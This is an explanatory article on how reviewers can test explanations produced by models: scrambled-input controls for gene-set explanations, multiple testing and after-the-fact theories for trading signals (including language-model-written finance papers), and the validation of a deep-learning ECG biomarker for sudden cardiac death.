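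Better predictions don't guarantee better explanations. In *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* (2020), randomised networks generally predicted less well than the original network, but before a correction they highlighted known regulators of the immune process about as strongly.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, show how such results can arise. They shuffled the outcomes of P-NET's 1,013 patients, so there was nothing real to learn, and trained the network 51 times. As expected, its predictions were close to guessing. Yet it consistently gave high importance to some genes and pathways, largely because of their position in the network.

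They then subtracted these scores from the scores P-NET gave with the real outcomes. The androgen receptor gene, which has a well-known role in prostate cancer, still scored highly, but TP53, one of the most famous cancer genes, fell below zero. A reviewer tracing an explanation that cited TP53 would have found thousands of supporting papers, even though TP53's original high score came from the network's layout. TP53 may still matter in prostate cancer, but P-NET's ranking is not evidence that it does.

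A model's accuracy is a useful first check on its explanation. Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, planted a signal in one gene and found that P-NET ranked this gene first whenever it predicted better than chance. When it did not, its rankings were meaningless. But in real data on inherited mutations, P-NET predicted poorly and still ranked BRCA2, a well-known cancer gene, first. The researchers take this as a sign that the data contains relevant information. It may, but given their simulation results, a ranking from a model this inaccurate needs other support.

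### Running the explanation on scrambled input

These experiments suggest a control for any explanation. Researchers can break the relationship the explanation describes, keep everything else as similar as possible, and count how often the same procedure still produces a respectable answer.

| The explanation claims that | Scramble | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| These genes share a pathway | The genes, replacing them with random ones | The length of the list and how well studied the genes are |
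| This pathway drives the prediction | The connections in the network | The number of connections |
| These genes are linked to the disease | The patients' diagnoses, then retrain the model | The patients' data and the training method |
| These findings support the diagnosis | The findings, swapping them between patients | The requested diagnosis and the prompt |

The reviewer should replace well-studied genes with other well-studied genes, because these belong to more known pathways. In Ye's experiment, GPT-4.1's unsupported answers were mostly familiar pathways that share genes with many other pathways. If the reviewer used little-studied replacements, the scrambled lists would produce fewer plausible answers just because their genes belong to fewer known pathways, and the real explanation would look better than it is.

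Suppose that specialists, who don't know which inputs are real, accept the explanations for 95 of 100 real inputs and 76 of 100 scrambled ones. An acceptable explanation is then only 95/76 = 1.25 times as likely with real input as with scrambled input. GPT-4 was at least 98/13 ≈ 7.5 times as likely to name a function for a real gene set as for a random one. If half of the gene sets were real and half random, about 88% of those for which it named a function would be real. GPT-4 could therefore usually detect that the genes had something in common, but these figures don't show whether it named the right function.

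The reviewer can also test a single explanation. She chooses a score in advance, such as the number of listed genes in the best-matching pathway, and runs the whole procedure on 99 scrambled versions. If four of them score at least as well as the real one, the probability of doing this well by chance is about

(4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 5%.

Each scrambled run has to search for its own best pathway, because the real run did. If the reviewer checks the scrambled lists only against the pathway found for the real list, the control will be far too easy to pass.

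An explanation that passes the shuffling test can still be wrong about the cause. In the simulated kidney data, insulin would have passed easily. It was associated with kidney disease without causing it, and shuffling the diagnoses destroys non-causal associations as well as causal ones.

### When a claim cannot be traced

If the reviewer finds no source for a claim, the literature may be incomplete, her search may have missed the source, or the model may have invented the claim.

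Gaps in the databases are common. In *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* (2023), a study of inflammatory bowel disease, only a third of the genes could be connected to a KEGG pathway. GPT-4 confidently named a function for 97 of the 260 experimental gene sets that Hu and colleagues could not adequately match in a standard database of gene functions. For one set of 13 proteins, the best match in the database shared only one gene with the set, but GPT-4 identified most of the proteins as helping to sort and transport material inside cells. A reviewer who consulted only the database would have called that explanation untraceable.

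A search can also fail because the same pathway may have different names. GPT-4.1 tended to use KEGG's short titles even for genes taken from Reactome, which often describes the same biology differently. When Ye required exact titles, the share of GPT-4.1's pathways that seemed to exist fell from 96.7% to 83.1%. The reviewer should therefore try synonyms and broader terms, and look up individual genes.

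She can measure how good her search is by trying it on links of the same kind that she knows are published. Suppose that she thinks there is a 60% chance that a claim is in the literature, and her search finds 80% of the known links. If it finds nothing, the probability that the claim is published falls to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 23%.

It would fall to about 7% with a search that finds 95% of known links. So it may be worth asking a librarian or a specialist to search again before concluding that nobody has described the link.

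A reviewer needs evidence against a claim to conclude that it is false. Hu's scientists counted a statement as unverified if they found no support within about ten minutes. Of the 49 sentences that failed, 15 put a gene in the wrong category. For example, one linked WDTC1 to cell division and cell death, when research had linked it to fat cells and obesity. The other 34 were speculation that the scientists could not confirm. A claim might be true even if the explanation cites a source that doesn't exist.

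If the reviewer finds nothing that supports or contradicts a claim, she should mark it as untraced and record where she searched and the search terms she used. An explanation that depends on an untraced claim can't count as established medicine, but the claim may be worth investigating as a new mechanism if it passes the other tests.

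## Judging an economic theory offered for a trading signal

A reviewer may find that nobody has published a medical claim, but she can find a respectable economic theory for almost any pattern in share prices. For example, she can explain high returns at indebted companies as investors' reward for the risk of bankruptcy, and low returns as the result of reckless managers borrowing too much and investors being slow to notice. She therefore learns very little from finding an accepted theory that fits. She needs to know how many signals the researchers tried, whether they wrote the theory before or after they saw the result, and what else the theory predicts.

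### How a signal gets its theory

A signal is a number that ranks shares. For example, researchers might divide each company's current assets by its earnings, buy the tenth of shares with the highest ratio and bet against the tenth with the lowest. The strategy earns the difference between the two groups' returns. To judge whether past profits could be luck, the researchers calculate a t-statistic:

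t = average monthly return ÷ (monthly volatility ÷ √number of months)

If the strategy's returns have a volatility of 3.5% a month, 30 years of data give a standard error for the mean monthly return of 3.5 ÷ √360 ≈ 0.18 percentage points. The strategy must average about 0.37% a month to reach a t-statistic of 2, the usual minimum. A t-statistic below −2 is just as useful, because investors can swap the two groups.

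Suppose one researcher writes down that a high ratio should lead to high returns, and then runs the test. If the signal is worthless, it has only a 2.3% chance of passing in the direction she predicted. A second researcher runs the test first and then writes a theory to fit the result. He would have written a different theory if the result had been the reverse, so the theory's agreement with the result is no evidence for it.

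Academics call writing a theory after seeing the result HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", and usually disapprove of it. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, point out that Newton did it too. According to legend, he saw the apple fall before he had a theory of gravity. But his theory also explained the tides and the motion of the planets, not just falling objects. Other theories written after the result can gain support in the same way, by predicting something their authors haven't looked at yet. Writing the theory first adds little credibility if the author wrote fifty theories and mentions only the one that worked.

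### Thirty thousand worthless signals

Suppose researchers test 30,000 signals that are all worthless and independent of one another. Each has a 4.55% chance of a t-statistic above 2 or below −2, so the number that pass is about

30,000 × 0.0455 ≈ 1,400.

The researchers could raise the threshold with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate, usually 5%, by the number of tests. Here, a signal would need a t-statistic of about 4.8 to pass. They could also test the survivors on a later period. A worthless signal has a 2.3% chance of passing again in the same direction, so only about 31 worthless signals would be left.

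Both remedies also discard real signals. The table adds 300 real signals, each with an assumed average t-statistic of 3, to the 30,000 worthless ones.

| Test | Worthless signals that pass | Real signals that pass | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond 2 | 1,365 | 252 | 16% |
| Beyond 3 | 81 | 150 | 65% |
| Beyond 4.8 | fewer than 1 | 11 | over 99% |
| Beyond 2, then again in a later period of equal length | 31 | 212 | 87% |

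Testing on the later period works best, since it removes nearly all the worthless signals and keeps most of the real ones, but it takes another 30 years. With only ten years of new data, the average t-statistic of a real signal falls to about 1.7, and the signal passes 39% of the time. Researchers can hold back part of the historical data instead, but this works only if they look at it once and no language model with look-ahead bias helped to choose the signals.

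Real candidate signals are not independent, because many share inputs. This doesn't change the average number that pass by luck, but lucky passes tend to come in groups. Fifty related signals can all seem to confirm one another when they passed because of the same lucky streak.

### Several finished theories for one result

Novy-Marx and Velikov showed how easily a language model can supply the theories. They began with 31,460 candidate signals. Each was either the ratio of two items from company accounts or the yearly change in one item divided by another item. They screened the signals as follows.

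| Requirement | Signals left |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 31,460 |
| Not a duplicate | 29,315 |
| At least 30 stocks | 25,852 |
| Data up to December 2023 | 19,834 |
| At least 360 months of data | 17,074 |
| Significant difference between top and bottom tenths | 7,102 |
| Also between top and bottom fifths | 1,249 |
| Also with groups based on New York Stock Exchange companies | 808 |
| Also with companies weighted by market value | 640 |
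| Also after adjusting for six known factors | 183 |
| Also after comparison with closely related published signals | 96 |

These tests are demanding. Weighting companies by market value, for instance, removes signals that work only for tiny firms. In the first test, 7,102 of the 17,074 signals passed, while chance alone would let through about 5%, or 854, so the accounts contain more than noise. However, every test used the same threshold of 1.96 and the same stretch of history, so a lucky signal could pass several of them, and some of the 96 may still be flukes.

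GPT-3.5-turbo named each signal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three complete papers about it, each with a different theory. The version in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), has 95 signals. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.1 to write four papers for each signal, 380 in all, in roughly 12 hours.

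The prompts printed in the working paper stated that the signal predicts stock returns and asked for about 300 words on the economic mechanisms behind it, with citations for each claim. They did not give the model the option to answer that there might be no mechanism. GPT-4 had such an option when it was asked to explain random sets of genes, and it usually took it.

Even the signals' names can mislead. The "Inventory Efficiency Ratio" is the yearly change in a company's common stock divided by its cost of goods sold, so it contains no inventory figure. "Inventory Adjusted Cash Flow" is the change in common stock divided by the money customers owe, so it contains neither inventory nor cash flow. Of the 95 signals listed in the working paper, 37 are changes in common stock divided by something and another 22 are changes in long-term borrowing divided by something, so more than half the list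 is about companies raising money. A reader who saw only the papers might think they reported dozens of separate discoveries about inventories, taxes and efficiency.

In a preliminary check, most of the model's references to famous papers in leading journals were accurate, but it sometimes made up sources when citing more specific or recent work. The working paper does not report how often this happened. Checking the references would catch the invented sources, but it would not show which theory was right.

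The project page for *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* lists the four approaches. One let the model choose a theory. The other three make roughly the following claims, which lead to different predictions.

| Theory | Why the signal works | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion of information | Investors take time to notice what the accounts reveal | The effect is stronger in companies that few analysts follow, and fades once investors know about it |
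| Production-based | Companies invest more when investors will accept lower returns | The signal tracks how much companies invest |
| Consumption-based | Investors demand more from shares that fall when they have to cut their spending | The strategy loses money in recessions |

Two theories can each explain part of a return. But if every signal has one main cause, at least three of the four papers on each signal are wrong about that cause, which is at least 285 of the 380 papers. All four have the same statistics, the same structure and equally confident prose, so polish is no reason to prefer one theory over the others. A reviewer who receives only one paper should remember that the other three would have looked just as good.

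This isn't evidence against the signals, which passed their tests before the model wrote anything, and it doesn't show that all the theories are false. Novy-Marx and Velikov recommend judging an economic story partly by the new predictions it makes beyond the result it was written to explain. A reviewer can do this with the third column of the table. If the effect is just as strong in companies that hundreds of analysts follow, slow diffusion is probably the wrong explanation.

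### Whether theory helps a signal last

In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) tested whether signals with a good theory do better after publication than signals from a blind search. This Chen is not the one who studied Gemma's economic forecasts. For each published signal they took from finance journals, they searched about 29,000 accounting ratios for those with a t-statistic beyond 2 over the same years. They then compared how the published signals and the ratios performed after those years ended.

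On average, the published signals, which had theory and peer review behind them, kept 53% of their original returns, and the mined ones kept 51%. For a strategy that had earned 1% a month, that is a difference of 0.02 percentage points a month.

The blind search also found many of the same ideas. Using only data from 1963 to 1980, it found that companies investing heavily or issuing shares were likely to do badly. Academics published papers on both patterns decades after that period.

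This result differs from the calculation with 30,000 worthless signals because some of the candidates here were not worthless. About 6,000 of the 29,000 passed, when about 1,300 would have passed by chance, so at most about a fifth of the passes were luck. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann also tested 3,160 strategies based on a worthless source, the letters in companies' stock symbols. One such strategy was to buy every company whose symbol starts with A and bet against those that start with B. The strategies that passed earned about nothing afterwards.

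They conclude that it matters whether the selection favours patterns that last, but not how much mining researchers do or whether they start with the theory or the data. This is right about the average signal. If the researchers in the earlier example tested twice as many signals of the same kind, twice as many worthless ones and twice as many real ones would pass, so the share would still be 16%.

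An investor who is shown one impressive signal needs to know how many others were tested, because a fund manager selling a signal has usually picked the best of a larger set. The best of 100 worthless signals typically has a t-statistic of about 2.7, and the best of 30,000 about 4.2. Whether the theory came before or after the signal also matters to a reviewer who has to approve the theory, because a signal can make money for years for reasons unrelated to it.

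"Half survives" is also an average, so it could mean that every signal keeps half its return, or that half the signals keep all of theirs and the rest become worthless. Returns have weakened over time. For the themes that were strongest from 1963 to 1980, returns after 2004 were only about 40% as large as in those earlier years.

#### Risk theories and mispricing theories

Some theories predict how long a signal will last. A signal that works because investors make a mistake should weaken once they read about the mistake, but one that works because the shares are risky should survive, since knowing about a risk doesn't remove it.

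Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann read the original papers behind 173 published signals. The papers explained 105 of them by mispricing and 34 by risk, and gave no clear explanation of either kind for the other 34. The signals explained by risk lost about 66% of their returns, while the others lost 43%, although the risk-based signals should have lasted best. Because there were so few of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from losing about 6 percentage points less than the others to losing 51 points more, so they may not have done worse. But there is strong evidence that they decayed, which the theories predicted would not happen.

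More mathematics didn't help either. Only 24 of the signals had a formal model behind them, and those with the most elaborate models did worst. One such model explained why companies that own a lot of real estate are riskier and should earn more. It matched many features of the American economy, but the signal earned only 0.08% a month from 2005 to 2023. With only six models of this type, the evidence is weak, but it doesn't suggest that rigour protects a signal.

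Anyone with even a crude economic theory could have predicted that searching company accounts would work and searching stock symbols would not. Theory seems to be good for deciding where to look, but it has been much less useful for predicting which of the patterns researchers find there will last, at least in the journals' work from 1973 to 2016, the period the comparison covers.

A theory can also help an investor decide when to stop using a signal. Suppose a fund trades on a signal because it believes the information spreads slowly. If analysts start publishing the same figure every morning, the theory implies that the profits should disappear, and the manager can sell before the losses come. Without a theory, she has to judge from the returns alone. At a volatility of 3.5% a month, five years of returns leave a standard error of 0.45 percentage points on the average monthly return, which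 is more than the 0.37% that the signal in the first example earned. But a theory helps only if it is true. A fund that wrongly believes it is being paid for risk may keep using a signal for a decade after it stops working, because its theory leads it to expect losses.

#### An agent that gives its reasons first

In *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 propose trading signals and give reasons for them before it saw how they performed. Of 270 valid proposals, 159 were significant in the direction Claude predicted and 8 were significant in the opposite direction. If Claude's reasons had been no better than chance at predicting direction, about half of the 167 significant signals should have gone the opposite way.

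This is less impressive than it looks, because the agent revised its proposals after each round using results from the same data, and a model trained on the finance literature already contains a lot of information about which signals worked. The agent's success rate was lowest, at 47%, when it reasoned from first principles.

The researchers narrowed the 159 signals to 38 that worked independently of one another. A Bonferroni threshold of 3.81 left 24, and adjusting for five well-known factors left only 8. Luck was a smaller problem than repetition, since most of the apparent discoveries were known effects described in new terms. Two signals passed every test. One flags companies that already have large debts and are rapidly adding buildings and equipment, which the agent took as a sign of reckless management. If such companies had earned high returns, bankruptcy risk would have explained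 that just as well.

### The 12,000-feature model and the simple strategy behind it

The best-known argument over an old effect in a new model concerns the market-timing model that performed well with 12,000 features and 12 months of training data. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. An earlier version of the paper's abstract attributed the complex models' gains largely to their "remarkable ability to predict recessions". At least six papers had challenged the findings by August 2025, according to Brown (2025) in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*.

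Nagel, one of the critics, wrote down a simple strategy that does nearly the same thing:

bet = 0.05 ÷ (variance of the predictors) × (12/78 × latest monthly return + 11/78 × the one before + … + 1/78 × the oldest)

Like the model, the formula buys after the market has risen and takes smaller positions when the predictors are volatile. Nagel measured each strategy's abnormal return, the part that exposure to the market doesn't explain. The t-statistic was 2.4 for the complex model, which uses 12,000 features, and 3.7 for the formula. When he also adjusted for the formula's returns, the complex model's abnormal return fell by about two-thirds, and its t-statistic dropped to 0.9.

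The formula also explains how the strategies behave around recessions. The predictors tend to be less volatile outside recessions, so both strategies bet more then and less as a recession approaches. An investor looking at a chart of the model's positions would see them shrink before several recessions and could reasonably think the model had predicted those recessions.

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or findings. They rely partly on a placebo test. When they replaced the predictors with artificial ones that moved just as slowly, the model stopped working, which suggests that the real predictors contain information. Nagel answers that the artificial predictors had constant volatility, so if the strategy works by betting less when predictors are volatile, the placebo removed the changes in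 volatility it depends on. When he altered the predictors but kept those changes, the model still worked.

Nagel's argument is the stronger one, but his test can't rule out that changes in the predictors' volatility help to forecast returns. He acknowledges that they may, and his placebo kept them. Still, this would be a much smaller claim than the original, and forecasting from those changes wouldn't require 12,000 features.

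Guo and colleagues, who trace the performance to the average return over the past 12 months, also split the history at 1975. The table shows Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, for their version of the model.

| | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Betting on the past 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Model with 12,000 features | 0.56 | 0.34 |

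The model beat the market only while the simple average did. Guo and colleagues also ran a version of the model 100 times with predictors from other, randomly chosen periods. With the real predictors, its Sharpe ratio was lower than in about two-thirds of those runs.

Large models may still be able to predict returns. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) finds gains from complexity in models that compare individual stocks, provided that the model selects only some of its features. Nagel also thinks that models of this kind may learn something real. One of them did much better with 30 years of training data than with 12 months, as expected if it were learning. The market-timing model did better with 12 months than with longer periods, which should have been a warning that it might not be learning.

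Reviewers can apply both checks to other models by asking whether more training data helps and how much of the model's return is left after adjusting for a few simple strategies. If nothing is left, an elaborate theory about what the model has discovered is unnecessary, even if the model makes money. The simple strategy may have no accepted theory either. Nagel regards its success as a coincidence of the historical data. An investor who learns that her complex model is a momentum strategy still doesn't know whether momentum will work next year.

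### Questions about a single trade

An investor choosing a fund can seldom run these tests herself, but she can ask the manager to explain one trade. The CFA Institute's *The Question That Reveals Whether a Quant Manager Can Explain a Single Trade* (2026) recommends naming a position from last quarter and asking which signals led to it and why. It describes three kinds of answer.

In a strong answer, the fund manager names the signals behind a trade and explains the economic logic for their effect. In a standard answer, the manager names the signals but can't explain why they should have had that effect. In a concerning answer, the manager points to the fund's overall performance or admits that the firm trusts the model's outputs without understanding them. Some managers instead describe their whole research process, and that description may be accurate but would be the same for any trade.

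These categories are more useful for finding managers who don't know what their model did than for checking the economic logic. Suppose a fund bet against an indebted company that was building new factories, and the manager explains that the company's executives were reckless. The CFA Institute would presumably call this a strong answer, but a language model could write it in seconds from a list of signals, and could defend the opposite trade just as quickly. The article warns that attribution charts can give a false sense of understanding, and a good story told in a meeting can do the same.

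The investor should choose the trade herself and include some that lost money. The signal from the first example, with its t-statistic of 2, loses money in about 46% of months. A manager who has an economic reason for every winner and calls every loser bad luck is probably explaining the outcomes instead of the decisions. She can then ask:

| Question | A useful answer | An answer that shows little |
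|---|---|---|
| What would the model have done if these signals had been average that day? | "We reran it, and it would not have made the trade." The signals mattered. | A chart of each signal's contribution, which nobody has tested |
| When did you write down the reason? | A dated note from before the first test. The theory could have failed. | "It came out of the research." The theory may have been fitted to the result. |
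| How many signals did you try? | A log that includes the failures. She can work out how many would pass by luck. | "Only the good ones reach the portfolio." The t-statistic is impossible to interpret. |
| What if the same signal had predicted high returns? | "Our theory would have been wrong." | A second theory, which suggests that the first explains nothing |
| What else does the theory predict? | A prediction about other companies or periods, with the result, even if it is mixed | More detail about the same trade |
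| What is left after you adjust for momentum and other simple strategies? | A figure with its margin of error | "Our model is far more sophisticated than that." So was the one with 12,000 features. |
| What would make you stop using the signal? | A condition the firm wrote down in advance | "We monitor it closely." No result would count against the theory. |

A signal may fail next year even if the manager answers all of these questions well. If he can answer only the first, he knows what the model did but not why the signal should work, and the investor can treat it like any other unexplained pattern with a good record. If he can't answer even the first, his economic theory may not be the reason the model made the trade.

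## Testing a biological mechanism that nobody has described

Medical researchers can examine tissue and run trials, so if an accurate model seems to have found a new biological mechanism, they can test it in roughly this order:

1. Make the model's signal visible to people.
2. Turn it into a feature that anyone can measure without the model.
3. See how much of the model's accuracy that feature keeps by itself.
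4. Measure the feature in other populations and on other equipment.
5. Look for physical evidence of the mechanism, such as scarred tissue.
6. Intervene, ideally in a randomised trial, and see whether patients do better.

A signal can survive the fourth step and still come from a machine's settings instead of the body. Two older cases show both outcomes.

### Sex in the retina and race in the X-ray

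In 2018, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google reported in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* that a model could identify a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, with an AUROC of 0.97. Eye doctors couldn't do this and didn't know of any difference to look for.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) looked for undescribed differences between men's and women's retinas. They trained a model to tell the two apart in photographs, then used visualisations of what it responded to to form 14 hypotheses. A second set of photographs supported nine of them, and a third set supported five of those nine. Men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and more branching points, the vessels covered more of one quadrant, and the area around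 the optic nerve was darker. The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been guessing patients' sex before the training and did much better after it.

The second round of testing makes the result convincing, because a false hypothesis will rarely pass twice by luck. The result shows how male and female retinas differ, but not why.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on data from outside the training set. Radiologists can't do this. Body mass index alone reached only 0.55 and the pattern of diseases 0.61, so these obvious explanations don't account for the result.

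*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (Lotter, 2024) gives part of the answer. In two popular datasets, technical settings used in taking and processing the images influenced the predictions, partly because the settings differed between racial groups in the original data. Lotter thinks many other factors probably contribute. Anyone who had taken the model's success at new hospitals as proof of an undiscovered anatomical difference would have been at least partly wrong.

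### Predicting sudden death from a heart tracing

*An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) is the most complete recent attempt at these steps. Its three claims need to be assessed separately. The evidence is strong for the first, that a model can predict sudden cardiac death from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The second, that scattered scarring in the heart muscle explains the signal, is a hypothesis. Only a trial can settle the third, that the patients the model flags would benefit from treatment.

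Sudden cardiac death usually starts with an arrhythmia that stops the heart from pumping. An implanted defibrillator can detect the arrhythmia and end it with a shock. Doctors choose who gets one mainly by ejection fraction, an ultrasound measurement of how much of its blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Ejection fraction is a poor guide, since most people who die suddenly never had it measured, and two-thirds of the defibrillators implanted because of a low result never deliver a life-saving shock.

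Obermeyer and colleagues collected all 441,614 ECGs recorded in the Swedish region of Halland from 2010 to 2016 and linked them to death certificates. They trained the model to predict whether a patient would die suddenly of a cardiac cause within a year. Before any analysis, they set aside a random 40% of the patients and did not touch that data until *Nature* had provisionally accepted the paper. They then retrained the model on the other 60%, froze it and ran it on the patients they had set aside. Few teams take this precaution, which rules out that the researchers tuned the model to the test data.

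The model's AUROC was 0.872 (95% confidence interval 0.843 to 0.899) on ECGs from people under 80 in the untouched data, compared with 0.697 for a standard cardiovascular risk score. To decide whom to call high-risk, the researchers took the median rate of sudden death in the control groups of six defibrillator trials, 4.9% a year, and chose the largest group of people whose risk was reliably above it.

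| Group | Share of ECGs | Sudden cardiac death within a year |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk according to the model | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| Low ejection fraction | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| Both | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| Low ejection fraction, but not high-risk according to the model | 1.6% | 3.4% |

Only 13.9% of the model's high-risk group were known to have a low ejection fraction, so it is mostly finding people whom doctors had not suspected. It still misses most deaths. About 0.6% of all the ECGs preceded a sudden death, so the share that the high-risk group catches is

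2.2% × 7.0% ÷ 0.6% ≈ 26%.

And 93% of the ECGs it flags are not followed by a sudden death within the year.

### Drawing a riskier heartbeat

None of this shows what the model had detected. Heat maps were little help because, according to Obermeyer and colleagues, they show which parts of an input a model uses but not what it detects there. Comparing the ECGs of people who died with those of people who lived doesn't work well either, since two people's tracings differ in many ways unrelated to risk.

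The researchers trained a second model to draw heartbeats. It compresses a beat into 512 numbers and can rebuild the beat from them. They started with a real low-risk beat, changed its numbers slightly in the direction that raised the predicted risk, and rebuilt it. They repeated this until the beat ranked among the riskiest tenth, up to a limit of 2,000 times. This produced a version of the same person's heartbeat with a higher predicted risk, so comparing the two beats leaves out most of the irrelevant differences between people.

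Most of the changes were familiar to cardiologists. For instance, the overall direction in which electricity spreads through the heart tilted to the left, a known sign of a blockage in part of the heart's wiring. One change was new, and it appeared in aVL, one of the 12 angles, or leads, from which a standard ECG records the heart. In that lead, a low-risk beat rises to a peak, drops sharply below the baseline and comes back. In the riskier version, the drop was slurred and no longer went below the baseline.

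Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* quotes Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer who reviewed the paper: "We extracted new knowledge from an artificial intelligence model." The slur seems to be new, but the drawings are a less direct view of the model than this suggests. A separate version of the model, trained on single beats, guided the drawings, so they can't show an irregular rhythm. The version that predicts deaths reads ten seconds at a time. The drawings also stop at the riskiest tenth, while the high-risk group is the riskiest 2.2%, so they may not show what moves a patient from the riskiest tenth into the high-risk group.

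The researchers made riskier versions of only 56 beats, and did not do the same for the untouched 40% because it needed too much computation and human review. They consider this acceptable for generating hypotheses, which seems right as long as readers understand that the test on that 40% supports the prediction but not the slur.

### How much the slur explains

A drawn heartbeat might exploit some quirk of the predictor that no real heart produces. To test the slur on real patients, the researchers measured it with two numbers. The first is the average change in voltage between neighbouring samples, from the peak of the beat's main spike to the spike's end:

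average change = (|v₂ − v₁| + |v₃ − v₂| + … + |vₙ − vₙ₋₁|) ÷ number of steps

In an example with invented voltages, a sharp beat falls from 0.4 to −0.2 millivolts and returns to zero, all in 20 steps. The voltage moves 0.8 millivolts in total, or 0.04 per step. In a slurred beat that slides from 0.4 to zero in the same time, the voltage moves 0.4 millivolts, or 0.02 per step. The second number, which measures how abruptly the slope changes, is also lower for a slurred beat.

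Nature published its referees' comments with the paper, and the *Peer Review File* contains the most useful evidence about the slur. Referee 1 was surprised that a change in a single lead, aVL, should matter so much, and asked how well that lead predicts alone. The answers below are for the version the referees saw, which had less training data than the published one. In that version, about 0.5% of all ECGs preceded a sudden death.

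| Predictor | AUROC | Sudden deaths in its riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Average voltage change in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Abruptness in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| A model that sees only aVL | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| The full model | 0.84 | 6.1% |

People with the most slurred beats had roughly three times the average risk, so the slur does predict death. But it leaves most of the gap between guessing (0.5) and 0.84 unexplained. The model that saw only lead aVL did far better than either measurement of the slur, so even within that lead the model uses a lot of information that the two measurements don't capture. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that they highlight the slur as a source of hypotheses, not for its predictive power. That is fair, but even a mechanism that explained the slur perfectly would leave most of the model's accuracy unexplained.

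The same measurements also worked about as well in most other leads as in lead aVL, and slightly better by AUROC in lead III. The slur is easiest for a person to see in aVL, but that reflects human perception as well as the heart.

Referee 2 asked whether the slur was just another sign of the known wiring blockage, which also tilts the heart's electrical direction. The researchers put the slur and the tilt in one regression. When the average voltage change was one standard deviation lower, the risk of sudden death was about 0.10 percentage points higher. The corresponding figure for the tilt was about 0.08. The slur therefore seems to help predict sudden death beyond what the tilt predicts. But the second measurement, abruptness, no longer predicted sudden death significantly in aVL once the regression included the tilt and other standard measurements, although it did predict arrhythmias.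 The tilt is also an imperfect measure of the blockage, so some of the effect attributed to the slur may come from the blockage.

Another problem is that a small beat has small voltage changes, however sharp it is. The standard measurements the researchers list as controls include heart rate, the timing of each part of the beat and its electrical direction, but not its height. Dividing the average change by the beat's peak height would show whether shape or size predicts death.

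Anyone with a collection of ECGs could try this. The full model is harder to check because the researchers have not released its weights, the numbers it learned in training. When Referee 2 expressed disappointment, the researchers answered that they would prefer to release the weights but were unsure how European data protection law applies to a model trained on patients' records.

### The same model in America and Taiwan

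Obermeyer and colleagues ran the Swedish model unchanged on 251,858 ECGs from a health system in San Diego. American death certificates are hard to link to hospital records, so they tested whether the model predicted dangerous arrhythmias within a year. Its AUROC was 0.822. In the riskiest 2.2%, 29.1% of ECGs preceded a recorded arrhythmia, against 3.8% overall. The American hospitals stored their ECGs in a system from a different manufacturer, which makes a quirk of the Swedish equipment an unlikely explanation. (The data came from Dandelion Health, a company Obermeyer co-founded, as he discloses in his *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform* (2025).)

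The Taiwanese dataset is much smaller than the other two, but it separates cardiac arrests caused by arrhythmias from those with other causes, which the others don't. Death certificates often record a stroke or lung failure as a cardiac death, so the model might have learned to predict sudden deaths of every kind, including those that a defibrillator can't prevent. Researchers had investigated 257 cardiac arrests in a Taipei emergency department one by one and attributed 96 to arrhythmias. The model distinguished these 96 patients from other visitors to the department with an AUROC of 0.767, using ECGs typically taken about a year earlier. For the arrests with other causes, its AUROC was only 0.582. If the model only recognised sick people, it should have done about equally well on both groups.

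Referee 1 called these comparisons "forced" because the outcome and the kind of patient differed by country, and suggested moving them to the supplement or dropping them. The researchers kept them, arguing that no definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect and that a model which predicts it under three definitions is more believable than one tested on death certificates alone. They were right to keep the Taiwanese test in particular, because the model could easily have failed it.

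Two of their other answers are weaker. Referee 2 noticed that among the Swedes at highest risk, recorded arrhythmias rose more slowly than deaths, which might mean that some of those deaths had other causes. The researchers replied with a simulation that produced the same pattern when doctors tested the highest-risk tenth of patients about 10% less often, perhaps because these patients died before they could be tested. The simulation shows only that less frequent testing could explain the pattern.

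The other answer concerns the risk threshold. In the version the referees saw, the threshold that flagged 1.8% of Swedish ECGs flagged 22.6% of American ones, and the average predicted risk was almost six times as high in America (2.9% against 0.5%). The researchers reasonably attributed this to Americans' worse health and less equal access to care. After they retrained the model on more Swedish data, the Swedish threshold flagged only 3.4% of the same American ECGs, and the average predicted risk was 1.7 times as high in America (0.64% against 0.38%). Because the American patients were the same, most of the original gap must have come from the model.

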